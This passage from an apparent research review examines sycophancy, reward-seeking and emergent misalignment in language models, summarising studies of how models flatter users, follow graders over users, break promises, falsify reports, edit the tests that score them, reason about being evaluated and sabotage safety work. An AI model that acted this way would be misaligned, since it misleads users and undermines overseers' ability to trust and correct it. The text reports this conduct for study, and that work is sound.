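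This was not a controlled experiment, and the company's explanation is an early assessment of several changes made at once. It is still good evidence that developers can make a model noticeably worse for people by giving more weight to what people like. It also shows that reward signals differ greatly, since the older mixture had kept the behaviour within limits. The approval view is therefore more convincing as a claim about particular signals than about all human feedback.

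### What agreement does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, measured both how often models endorse what users do and how this affects them. They gave 11 models a total of 11,587 prompts of three kinds:

- On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more often.
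- On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had ruled that the writer was in the wrong, the models endorsed the writer in 51% of cases.
- On 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

The paper's headline finding is that models affirm users 49% more often than people do. This figure appears to be an average of differences in percentage points, which would put the models at about 87% on the advice requests. The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero because Cheng and colleagues selected posts in which the crowd had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with 51% of these posters, but this doesn't show how often they would side with a user in a typical quarrel.

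They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Those who talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who talked to the critical one, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. The effects in the imagined disputes were larger. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI system made them trust it less but did not reduce its influence.

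Participants also rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the live conversations they were 13% more willing to use the endorsing chatbot again. If developers trained models on those ratings, they would reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

The study compared endorsement with criticism but didn't include a group that received no advice, so it can't show whether the endorsing chatbot made people less conciliatory or the critical one made them more so. It also measured intentions on the same day. In the third experiment, some participants may have been in the right, so being more willing to apologise might not have helped them.

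*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared people who decided alone with people who talked to a chatbot first. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, after saying which way they were leaning. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet talking to it made the gap between the decisions of people with opposite leanings about a fifth smaller than it was among people who decided alone. Most of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed had expected the gap to widen.

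Even slanted advice contains information, and people who know that chatbots flatter can allow for it. On tasks with a right answer, talking with the chatbot made people's decisions slightly more accurate. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the convergence almost vanished, so flattery did have a downside. Users also found this version slightly less useful and less enjoyable.

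The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to. A chatbot can flatter someone with an investment problem and still supply facts, while someone who is angry with a sister mostly wants to know who was right. People may also prefer endorsement to criticism, as in the first study, without wanting more flattery than chatbots already give. In both studies, though, extra agreement left people worse informed or less willing to reconsider.

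### Whether newer models flatter less

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% in conversations designed to provoke them. But when Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their study to 102 other models, including the main consumer models of September 2026, every one gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. This imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024.

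Vladimir Gubailovsky's *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more* (2026), a report in the Russian magazine TechInsider, describes another study. Owen Queen and a colleague at Stanford repeated tests of 50 well-known model behaviours on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the behaviours had practically disappeared, but sycophancy was one of three that had grown stronger.

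These results can all be correct, because a developer can train away the forms of flattery it tests for while others persist or grow. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) finds that levels of social sycophancy differ between consumer chat sites and the programming interfaces that most researchers use. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Published scores for models tested without user information may therefore understate how much sycophancy a long-standing user with a saved history encounters.

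### Feedback that aims at needs

The main reply to this evidence is that developers have been asking for the wrong kind of feedback. *RLHS*, by Kaiqu Liang and co-authors (2025), proposes an alternative. Someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can influence the guess. In *RLHS*, a language model therefore simulates what happens next, and the rater sees the simulated outcome before rating the advice.

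In one experiment, a shopping assistant trained on immediate ratings learned to give customers false assurances about products. Satisfaction rose, but customers ended up with things that didn't meet their needs. Training on hindsight ratings, given after the outcome of a purchase was known, largely avoided this. In a study with human shoppers, the assistant trained on hindsight ratings was more helpful and earned higher satisfaction than the one trained on immediate ratings, although all of its training feedback had been simulated.

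The method suits shopping, because a customer soon finds out whether the television has the promised feature. A simulator would be much less reliable at predicting how a divorce or a change of career turns out, and its forecasts would come from the same kind of text as the assistant's advice. Ratings given in hindsight can also undervalue protection against rare disasters. Suppose that 95 of 100 people with a certain symptom are healthy and 5 are seriously ill. The healthy people give 5 stars to "don't worry" and 3 to "see a doctor", because the visit took up an afternoon. The ill people give 1 star to "don't worry" and 5 to "see a doctor". Reassurance averages 4.8 stars and the advice to see a doctor 3.1, even though every rating is honest and fully informed, because a five-star scale is too short to reflect what the visit was worth to someone whose life it saved.

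Written principles can directly describe the needs a model should serve. Under Anthropic's 2026 constitution, Claude should consider a user's long-term flourishing and encourage only the kinds of reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. Sharma and colleagues found some evidence that wording matters. They added an explicit request for truthful answers to the conversations scored by the reward model used for Claude 2. Choosing answers by these scores gave more truthful results than using the original scores. The reward model evidently contained information about truth that its ordinary scores did not fully reflect.

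Written principles can also fail to prevent sycophancy. OpenAI's principles already discouraged it when the company released the GPT-4o update. Kindly worded principles can even encourage sycophancy when an automated grader applies them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues identified values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to lead a grader to reward agreement. They trained one small model with grading rules that stressed these values and another with rules that played them down. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher in the first model. The effect is modest, and rules based on randomly chosen values also shifted inappropriate agreement, sometimes up and sometimes down.

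The most direct approach is to measure whether people's lives go better. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimise models for well-being, recommends tracking delayed outcomes such as regret and progress towards a person's goals. To limit paternalism, it would let the user choose the model's role. The model could disagree if it gave reasons, but the user could overrule it.

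*People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau et al., 2025) reports on a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Some spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, and 75% of them later said they had followed its advice. Two to three weeks afterwards, their well-being was no better than that of a comparison group who had chatted about hobbies. One conversation may be too little to change anyone's life, or the advice may have told people what they already knew. Either way, the trial suggests that training a model on well-being would be hard, because each conversation would provide a very weak signal. No known trial has compared a model trained on people's immediate ratings with one trained on how they fared later.

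### Whether models represent a user's interests

All of these methods would work better if models already represented what is good for a user separately from what will please that user, because training could then strengthen the influence of the representation of what is good. No known study has found such a separate representation, although several have found related results.

In each of the three models they studied, Yang and colleagues found a direction that raises or lowers sycophancy when researchers steer along it. They built it by contrasting answers that agree with a user's stated opinion with answers that disagree, so it captures agreement regardless of whether agreeing is good for the user. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that predicts which tasks a model will choose. The probe measures what the model's current character favours,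 which may not be what serves the person asking.

*Advising or Convincing?* (2026) comes closer, using probes to identify which side of a moral or policy question a model itself favours, whatever the user has said. Ministral agreed with the user's stated leaning on policy questions almost every time, yet a probe identified the side Ministral itself favoured with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. This is the gap between representation and behaviour that the approval view predicts. But when models were advising someone, they tended to give the user's leaning less weight and express their own verdict. That verdict, on student debt for example, can still serve a particular student's interests as poorly as flattery does.

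In the Tylenol experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues, the model distinguished a threat to the user from the user's mood. But the study was about emotions, and it didn't test whether the same activity in the model would respond to a ruinous loan or a wasted degree.

Researchers could look for a general representation of a user's interests by varying those interests and the user's wishes independently. For example, a user might ask whether to start taking ginkgo, a herbal supplement. In half the conversations, an earlier message mentions a blood thinner, which makes ginkgo risky. Separately, the researchers vary whether the user hopes to hear yes or no. They would find one direction in the model's activity from the change in risk and another from the change in hope, then test both on conversations about loans, leases and quarrels, which use different vocabulary. If the first direction tracked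 what was bad for people across all these subjects, regardless of what they hoped to hear, it would be a good candidate for a representation of their interests. The researchers could then change the model's activity along that direction, keeping the text of the conversation the same, to test whether the model's advice depends on it.

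## Whether trained models pursue the task or the grader's reward

Researchers have tested whether a model's behaviour depends on the grader by changing what the model believed about its grader, keeping the task the same, and checking whether the behaviour changed. They could test whether it depends on a user's interests in much the same way. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, published the main grader study with OpenAI in July 2026.

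### Why good behaviour can't settle the question

A bank's chatbot might tell a customer about a hidden fee because the customer needs to know, or because its grader rewards disclosure. As with the direct translator and the human simulator, both motives lead to the same score whenever the grader judges correctly, so high training scores and good test results don't show which motive the chatbot has.

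*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test, or a monitor that watches the finished system. A high score alone doesn't make a model reward-seeking, because a model can also score well out of habit, as Turner argued.

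One way to look for reward-seeking is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning that current models write before they answer. In one test, a user asked a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 for a random odd number, while a stray block of data in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. But models don't always write down their reasoning about the grader. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39–42%.

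Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt is also unreliable, because capable models may suspect a trap. When Højmark and colleagues put conflicting preferences in the user's message, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader over users by 40 percentage points and over OpenAI's leadership by 19. They then added one line of code-like text hinting that the task had a hidden purpose, and both figures turned slightly negative.

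### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore planted the beliefs through training. They had a language model write thousands of memos, news articles and textbook passages from a world in which a chosen claim is true, then trained the model under study to predict that text. This method, called synthetic document finetuning, tends to make a model answer and act as though the claim were true. The documents describe only what somebody prefers and never how AI systems behave, because the model might otherwise copy that behaviour, as the model trained on descriptions of Pangolin did when it answered in German.

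Planting a single belief in a model gives an ambiguous result. If a model learns that graders reward double quotation marks in code and starts using them, it may be pursuing the reward, or it may have inferred that users like them too. This kind of inference occurred in early trials, when a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read about a fictional EU law requiring a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style.

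The solution was to set the grader against another authority, which was either users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, the fictional EU law. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants some feature and the other authority wants its opposite. Another copy learns the reverse. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account on OpenAI's blog, call the difference between the copies the grader gap:

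grader gap = rate of the feature when the grader wants it and the other authority doesn't − rate of the feature when the other authority wants it and the grader doesn't

In an invented example, the copy that believes graders want double quotation marks and users want single ones uses double marks in 70 of 100 programs, and the copy with the opposite beliefs uses them in 30. The grader gap is the difference, 40 percentage points. A model that followed its beliefs about users to the same extent would have a gap of −40. A model that used double marks in 90 of 100 programs whatever it believed would have a gap of zero, because a fixed habit affects both copies equally.

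Percentages can hide an effect when a model already uses a feature nearly all the time, so the researchers mostly report the gap in log-odds, where each rate p becomes log(p / (1 − p)). On this scale, going from 90% to 98% is as large a change as going from 30% to 70% (about 1.69).

The features were deliberately trivial: two ways of building a list in the programming language Python, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. None of these choices has a right answer, so the model has little reason to change its style except to suit somebody's preference. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, half for each authority.

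### Testing the method on known cases

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python exercises, the measurement identified the right authority every time. For example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points against users on the list-building feature.

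The version trained to please users was harder to identify. On three other sets of coding tasks, its behaviour slightly favoured the grader on average. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and this version had learned its role least well. When it was asked whom it served, its answers named users 82% of the time, while the other two versions' answers named their authorities 99% and 94% of the time. Its gap had also shifted towards users compared with the original model's. This explanation is plausible, but it means that the change in the gap from one version of a model to another is more reliable than the gap's sign in any one version.

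These three models were also easy cases because their training examples contained reasoning about pleasing the authority. In one case, the reasoning was about writing code that would make Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proud. A harder test used two models that Redwood Research, a safety group, had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests that scored them. The table gives the grader gap on the list-building feature, averaged over the three rival authorities.

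| Model | Before training that taught cheating | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The planted documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of cheating would not explain the larger gaps. The models seem to have learned something more general about satisfying graders. Redwood separately had the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster than Kimi K2.5 did.

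### What happened during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then studied four checkpoints of o3, which OpenAI had saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run meant to improve capabilities. The checkpoints had no safety training. For each checkpoint, the researchers trained 36 copies to cover every combination of feature, pair of authorities and direction.

The grader gap, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, rose against all three rivals between the earliest and latest checkpoints. The gap between two authorities changed much less when neither was the grader, as with users and OpenAI's leadership. Reinforcement learning therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular, as Cotra's training-game argument predicts. The rise was clear on the short exercises, but on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma, the gap between the grader and users more likely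 shrank than grew.

Preferring certain quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one test, the model needed a restricted tool to finish a coding task but could get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

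| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of these documents. Documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task therefore changed little, while documents saying that the grader rewards honesty led it to keep its promise nine times in ten. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an example, the model's reasoning mentions that leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, then that the grader will run tests on the code, and the model uses the tool. In a second test, where the model faces penalties unless it falsifies regulatory reports, the gap between the effects of the two kinds of documents was again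 small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

The copies started from the same checkpoint and faced the same task, so comparing them gives stronger evidence about what governs behaviour than any single honest or dishonest answer. One copy usually kept its promise, but the comparison shows that most of its promise-keeping depended on a belief about the grader. An observer who saw only that copy might have concluded that the model respects promises.

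### Objections to the study

The gap might have grown only because later checkpoints made more use of the documents. All four checkpoints recalled the planted preferences about the grader almost perfectly when asked directly, but the later ones brought them up more often while working. Højmark and colleagues accept that this explains part of the rise. They recalculated the gap using only samples in which the model's reasoning recalled a preference correctly, and the gap still grew. However, this check is weaker than it sounds, because on the ten sets of tasks added to the original four, the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's samples.

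The reasoning also mentioned almost no preferences except the grader's. The late checkpoint may often have failed to take the other authority into account, rather than weighing the two and choosing the grader. Either failure could be equally bad for a user, but the remedies might differ. A reminder of what users want may be enough to correct an oversight, but a model that takes users' wishes into account and still overrides them needs different training.

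Another worry is that some of the documents are hard to believe. A model with more experience of graders might accept that one checks quotation marks but find it implausible that a chief executive issues policies about them. The researchers had the early and late checkpoints rate the documents' realism out of 20. The late checkpoints' ratings were 0.2 to 0.9 points lower, with no clear disadvantage for documents about the grader's rivals. The researchers call this weak evidence, since a model's stated rating may not match how strongly it came to believe the documents in training.

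Models might also recognise the planted beliefs as fake and hide their real tendencies. An automated scan of about 80,000 samples, followed by manual checks, found only one in which a model wrote that the planted information might be a red herring. The scan could detect only written doubts, and Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether the method will work on more capable models.

Another possibility is that skilled programmers associate code with graders more than with users or executives. Setting the grader against PEP 8, Python's official style guide, would test this, but the researchers have not yet done so. They point out that the gap also rose on average in scenarios about problems like falsified records and disabled monitors. But the model still had to write code in those scenarios, so this result only partly answers the objection.

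The study covers one training run and mostly short tasks. It took many attempts to find documents and settings that worked, so finding no gap in a new model could mean either that the model wasn't seeking reward or that the documents had failed to change its behaviour.

The grader gap also cannot show why a model follows its grader. One model may pursue approval for its own sake, while another may use approval to protect some other aim from further training. Apollo Research reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 sometimes considers how its actions in training will shape its later behaviour, as the second kind of model would need to do. Researchers could try to distinguish the two by making a model believe that graders still score its answers but nobody will use the scores. A model that values the score itself should keep following the grader, while one that uses the score to protect another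 aim should have less reason to.

### Reasoning about oversight

OpenAI had already found that the same o3 run increased the model's reasoning about graders. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story in the prompt. For example, a model asked to file a fictional company's records might reason about what the scoring program checks. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model wrote that it was probably in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during the run. That share stayed at zero on capability tests, but broader metagaming rose on both kinds of test. In at least one test, metagaming rose while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

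A model can think about its grader and then ignore it, so metagaming is different from reward-seeking. In a test where models answer a survey about seeking power, o3 reasoned more and more about what the test rewarded, but its rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it began. OpenAI also found the reasoning hard to detect with keyword searches, because the model increasingly used terms such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it.

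The alignment training that OpenAI applied before releasing o3 had mixed effects. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. On a test in which high scores would block the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%. On the test with falsified records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. That last result could mean o3 had learned to be honest for good reasons, or that it had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. OpenAI is working on ways to distinguish between these two explanations.

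OpenAI confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03% of the replies it sampled from ordinary ChatGPT use. A casual question gives a model few signs that anybody is scoring it, so the low rate doesn't show how the model would behave if it noticed such signs.

Anthropic has found related signs in its own models. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the report on testing that accompanied the model's release, the company notes that the model tends to reason about how graders will score its outputs. Anthropic considers the effects on behaviour modest but the trend worth watching. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of the model's internal activity also detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

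Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, reports that reasoning about grading is significant and not always written down, that it increases during training, and that it is lower in settings like ordinary use. When the researchers steered the model's internal activity away from grader awareness, its behaviour in coding tasks changed and its reward fell, which shows that the representation of grader awareness affects what the model does. But the changes were mostly in style and presentation, and the researchers saw no severe increase in misbehaviour. Any good behaviour that depends on this representation may also weaken in ordinary use, where the model reasons less about grading.

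Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 remarks on being in a test much more often than earlier models did. But a model can notice that it is being tested without trying to work out what earns a high score.

### What this means for human feedback

The o3 results show that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend more on what it believes its grader wants. Earlier evidence for the approval view came mostly from models whose answers pleased raters, which could be habit. In the o3 experiments, planting beliefs about the grader changed the model's behaviour on the same task, which a fixed habit would not explain.

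But the training in this study aimed at capabilities rather than using human feedback. The planted documents described an automatic code grader, which applies one rule every time, so a model that works out the rule is reliably rewarded. Human raters are less consistent, though their shared tastes are still easy to learn. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to depend on context. A model might be most sensitive to graders in the setting where it was trained, whether that was rated conversations or code. So the study can't show whether o3 would tell a worried patient what a rater wanted to hear.

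The results also don't show how much reward-seeking remains in finished chatbots. Of two released models, the original gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 33 points on one feature, while Kimi K2.5 had a gap of only 2. Kimi's figure is hard to interpret because the documents were about OpenAI's graders and leadership, which may not influence a model from another company.

The findings are also consistent with the persona view. Training text includes many students who study the examiner instead of the subject, and reinforcement learning may have selected a character like that. If so, training that favours a different character might reduce the grader gap. But if the underlying network is what seeks reward, such training might only make it better at playing the new character.

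An experiment on human feedback could use the same method with different training. Researchers would make four versions of a model that had learned only from text and demonstrations. The first would get no further training. The second would learn from people's choices between answers to ordinary questions. The third would be a control, trained on the same answers but with the choices made by coin toss, to separate the effect of feedback from that of extra training. The fourth would learn by reinforcement learning to write code that a program checks.

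The researchers would then train two copies of each version on opposite sets of documents. In one set, raters reward reassurance and users want frank warnings. In the other, raters reward frank warnings and users want reassurance. Both copies would answer patients whose symptoms need a doctor's attention, and the grader gap would be the difference in how often they reassure. The explanations predict different results:

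| Further training | If human feedback teaches approval-seeking | If reward-seeking spreads from code to advice | If feedback teaches only a character or habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Small gap | Small gap | Small gap |
| People's choices | Large gap | Small gap | Small gap |
| Coin tosses | Small gap | Small gap | Small gap |
| Checked code | Small gap | Large gap | Small gap |

If the gaps are large both after training on people's choices and after training on checked code, that would suggest that each kind of training can teach a model to follow its grader. The researchers should also measure how often both copies give these patients the frank warning they need, because a model could have no grader gap and still reassure everyone out of a habit learned from raters.

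If none of the gaps were large, two checks would show whether to trust that result. When asked, each copy should be able to state what raters and users prefer, and a fifth copy, deliberately trained to please raters, should produce a large gap. If the fifth copy did not, the documents or the questions would need to change before the other results could be interpreted.

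## What the broad effects of narrow training show

Some researchers have trained models to behave badly in one narrow area and then looked for changes elsewhere. In 2025, Jan Betley and co-authors trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code containing a security flaw. The trained model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

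No example in the narrow training linked a flaw in a Python script to admiration for Nazis, so the link must have come from elsewhere, most likely the network's earlier training. Many people infer that models connect different kinds of wrongdoing internally, and therefore have a general representation of something like good and bad conduct that also influences what they do.

### The insecure-code experiment

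The users in the training examples wanted ordinary code, and the answers never mentioned the flaws. Betley and co-authors tested the trained model with eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck and what it would wish for. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that about 20% of the answers were misaligned. Betley and co-authors had picked those questions because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

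Betley and co-authors also trained two control models. One learned from secure code, and the other from the same insecure code, but with users in the training data requesting it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a course on security. Neither became broadly misaligned, so the insecure code alone can't explain why the original model did. They suggested that giving insecure code to an unsuspecting user implies bad intentions, whereas providing it on request doesn't.

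But the requests also gave the model a cue, and it might have learned to misbehave only when the cue is present. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conditional misalignment* by adding a note about preparing class materials to the eight questions. A GPT-4.1 model trained on requested insecure code gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with the note and almost never without it. With the note, the figure for GPT-4o was only 0.3%. The control therefore remains valid for the original model, GPT-4o, but in GPT-4.1 the requests seem to have confined the effect to certain contexts.

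Under the persona selection model, the bad behaviour spreads because someone who hides flaws in other people's code is probably malicious in other ways too. Marks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a case that doesn't involve wrongdoing. A model trained to use archaic names for birds said that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the late 19th century. To generalise like this, a model needs to represent which traits go together in a writer, but it doesn't need a concept of goodness.

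### The toxic persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the mechanism behind the effect. They first showed that it isn't limited to code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. Training on the incorrect answers from any of the subjects caused broad misalignment, while training on the correct ones did not. When asked how to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

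Reinforcement learning also caused broad misalignment when a grader rewarded inaccurate answers. A score carries much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues argue that such misalignment must be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

To find that representation, they trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activity as it processed text from its original training, which gave them 2.1 million directions. They picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad answers, steered the model along each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best. The most effective was a "toxic persona" direction, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, as Costa and Vicente note in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026). Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed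 misalignment in the versions trained on bad answers.

This is good evidence that a representation from ordinary text helps control the bad behaviour. The direction was active in every misaligned model the researchers examined, so its influence isn't just an artefact of steering. But the direction represents a kind of character, and a model could recognise villains by how they talk without representing what makes their conduct wrong. The change was also easy to reverse, since 200 harmless examples were enough to completely suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

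### When models learn to exploit rewards

Developers rarely train models on deliberately bad answers, but they often reward bad behaviour by accident. Monte MacDiarmid and co-authors at Anthropic studied this more realistic case in a paper published in November 2025. According to *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), the models first learned from text about ways to exploit rewards, then went through reinforcement learning on tasks where such exploits worked. At about the time they learned to exploit the rewards, they began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work. When models exploited rewards on real coding tasks, Wang and colleagues found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment.

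MacDiarmid and co-authors greatly reduced the spread by telling the model during training that exploiting the reward was allowed. Anthropic has used this method, called inoculation prompting, in training its production models. The result is hard to explain if the models were learning only to satisfy graders, because the exploit earned its reward with or without permission. It fits the persona explanation better, since using a permitted trick is weak evidence about a person's character.

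Dubiński and colleagues found that permitting a bad behaviour during training can also leave a cue that triggers it. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to give answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the trained models rarely or never identified as Hitler without that instruction, but nearly always did with it. They also identified as Hitler at substantial rates when instructed never to adopt unexpected characters, which suggests they were responding partly to the instruction's wording and not only to its meaning.

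In a test closer to Anthropic's training, GPT-4.1 learned from its own wrong answers to trivia questions. Afterward, instructions similar or opposite to the training instruction had no effect, but the exact training instruction still produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time. MacDiarmid and co-authors had also found that one model remained misaligned in some contexts after later training on human feedback.

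### Which models and which questions

Training on insecure code often does not cause emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on it and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became more misaligned in both training runs. Training on reckless medical advice made all 12 models more misaligned, but such advice is closer to what the test measured, since the test included questions about harm and safety.

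In the runs that ended in misalignment, models had learned 93% of the coding task on average by the last checkpoint before the misalignment became detectable. This is a problem for the simplest persona explanation, because if a model learned to write insecure code by becoming a malicious character, the malice should appear along with the code. The models seem to have learned a narrow habit first and something broader only with further training.

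Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation, which weakens with distance from the training data. Before training a model on harmful answers, they recorded its internal activity on the training requests and averaged it. They then measured how far the activity for each of 822 user prompts was from that average, as 1 minus the cosine similarity. GPT-5.4 scored how evil the trained model's answers to those prompts were, from 0 to 100. Prompts farther from the average tended to get less evil answers, with a mean rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. For the same models before training, the correlation was −0.07.

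A model that had become evil in general should give evil answers at any distance. Li and colleagues tested this by comparing four models trained on insecure code with versions they had only prompted to act evil. The table shows the correlation between distance and evil on a broader set of 2,000 prompts.

| Model | Trained on insecure code | Told to act evil | Shown eight evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
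| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |

The models told to act evil had an average correlation of −0.08, and Li and colleagues conclude that the trained models had not simply taken on an evil persona. But that average combines opposite results. In Gemma, the prompted version's answers became more evil with distance, while in Olmo the prompted and trained versions had almost the same figures. The two versions differ clearly in at most three of the four models.

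Distance predicts which prompts the training will affect, but it doesn't explain the central puzzle of why the affected answers are malicious instead of merely careless or full of code. Explaining that still requires some link between hidden security flaws and malice.

Li and colleagues have better evidence against a single representation of bad conduct. If there were one, different kinds of bad training should shift a model's activity in the same direction. In Olmo, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, whereas removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.3%. Part of the difference comes from format. In Qwen, bad medical content written as advice and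 the same content written as code gave directions with a similarity of only 0.46.

### Whether the models take on a consistent character

Some models that give harmful answers after narrow training still describe themselves as aligned, which might not be expected of a model that had adopted a villain's character. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and asked each version whether it resembled a description of an aligned AI system or a misaligned one. The versions trained on bad financial, medical and sports advice chose the misaligned system at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice always chose the aligned one. Yet when the researchers asked these three versions a set of questions ten times each, the versions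 gave at least one harmful answer to between 65% and 97% of the questions.

Other ways of asking give a less stark result. The three versions that called themselves aligned rated their own misalignment at 0.28 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 for the original model. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) found in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* that GPT-4.1 models rated themselves as more harmful after bad training and less harmful after corrective training. Across 15 versions, self-ratings correlated with actual harmfulness at 0.79.

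These results do little to test the persona view, because the persona could be a boastful villain, who would admit to being misaligned, or a deceitful one, who would deny it. They are more informative about representations. In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues found that the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were almost at right angles. If a single internal switch between good and bad controlled both, the two directions would have been similar.

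Costa and Vicente propose that bad training also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct, which they call persona-model collapse. They had models play 100 different people, such as a tour guide in the Himalayas, and rate 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5. GPT-4o gave extreme ratings, 0 or 5, in 19% of its answers before it was trained on insecure code and 73% afterward. Answers also varied more when a model was asked the same question repeatedly in the same role. The models did not detectably lose general knowledge.

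Much of this damage comes from the extra training itself, since extreme ratings also rose to 48% after training on secure code. The effect of training on insecure code also looks more like confusion than the adoption of a villain's values. Most of the models trained on it still rated care and fairness high when they answered without a role, whereas the original models rated both low when they played toxic characters.

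### Whether good conduct spreads too

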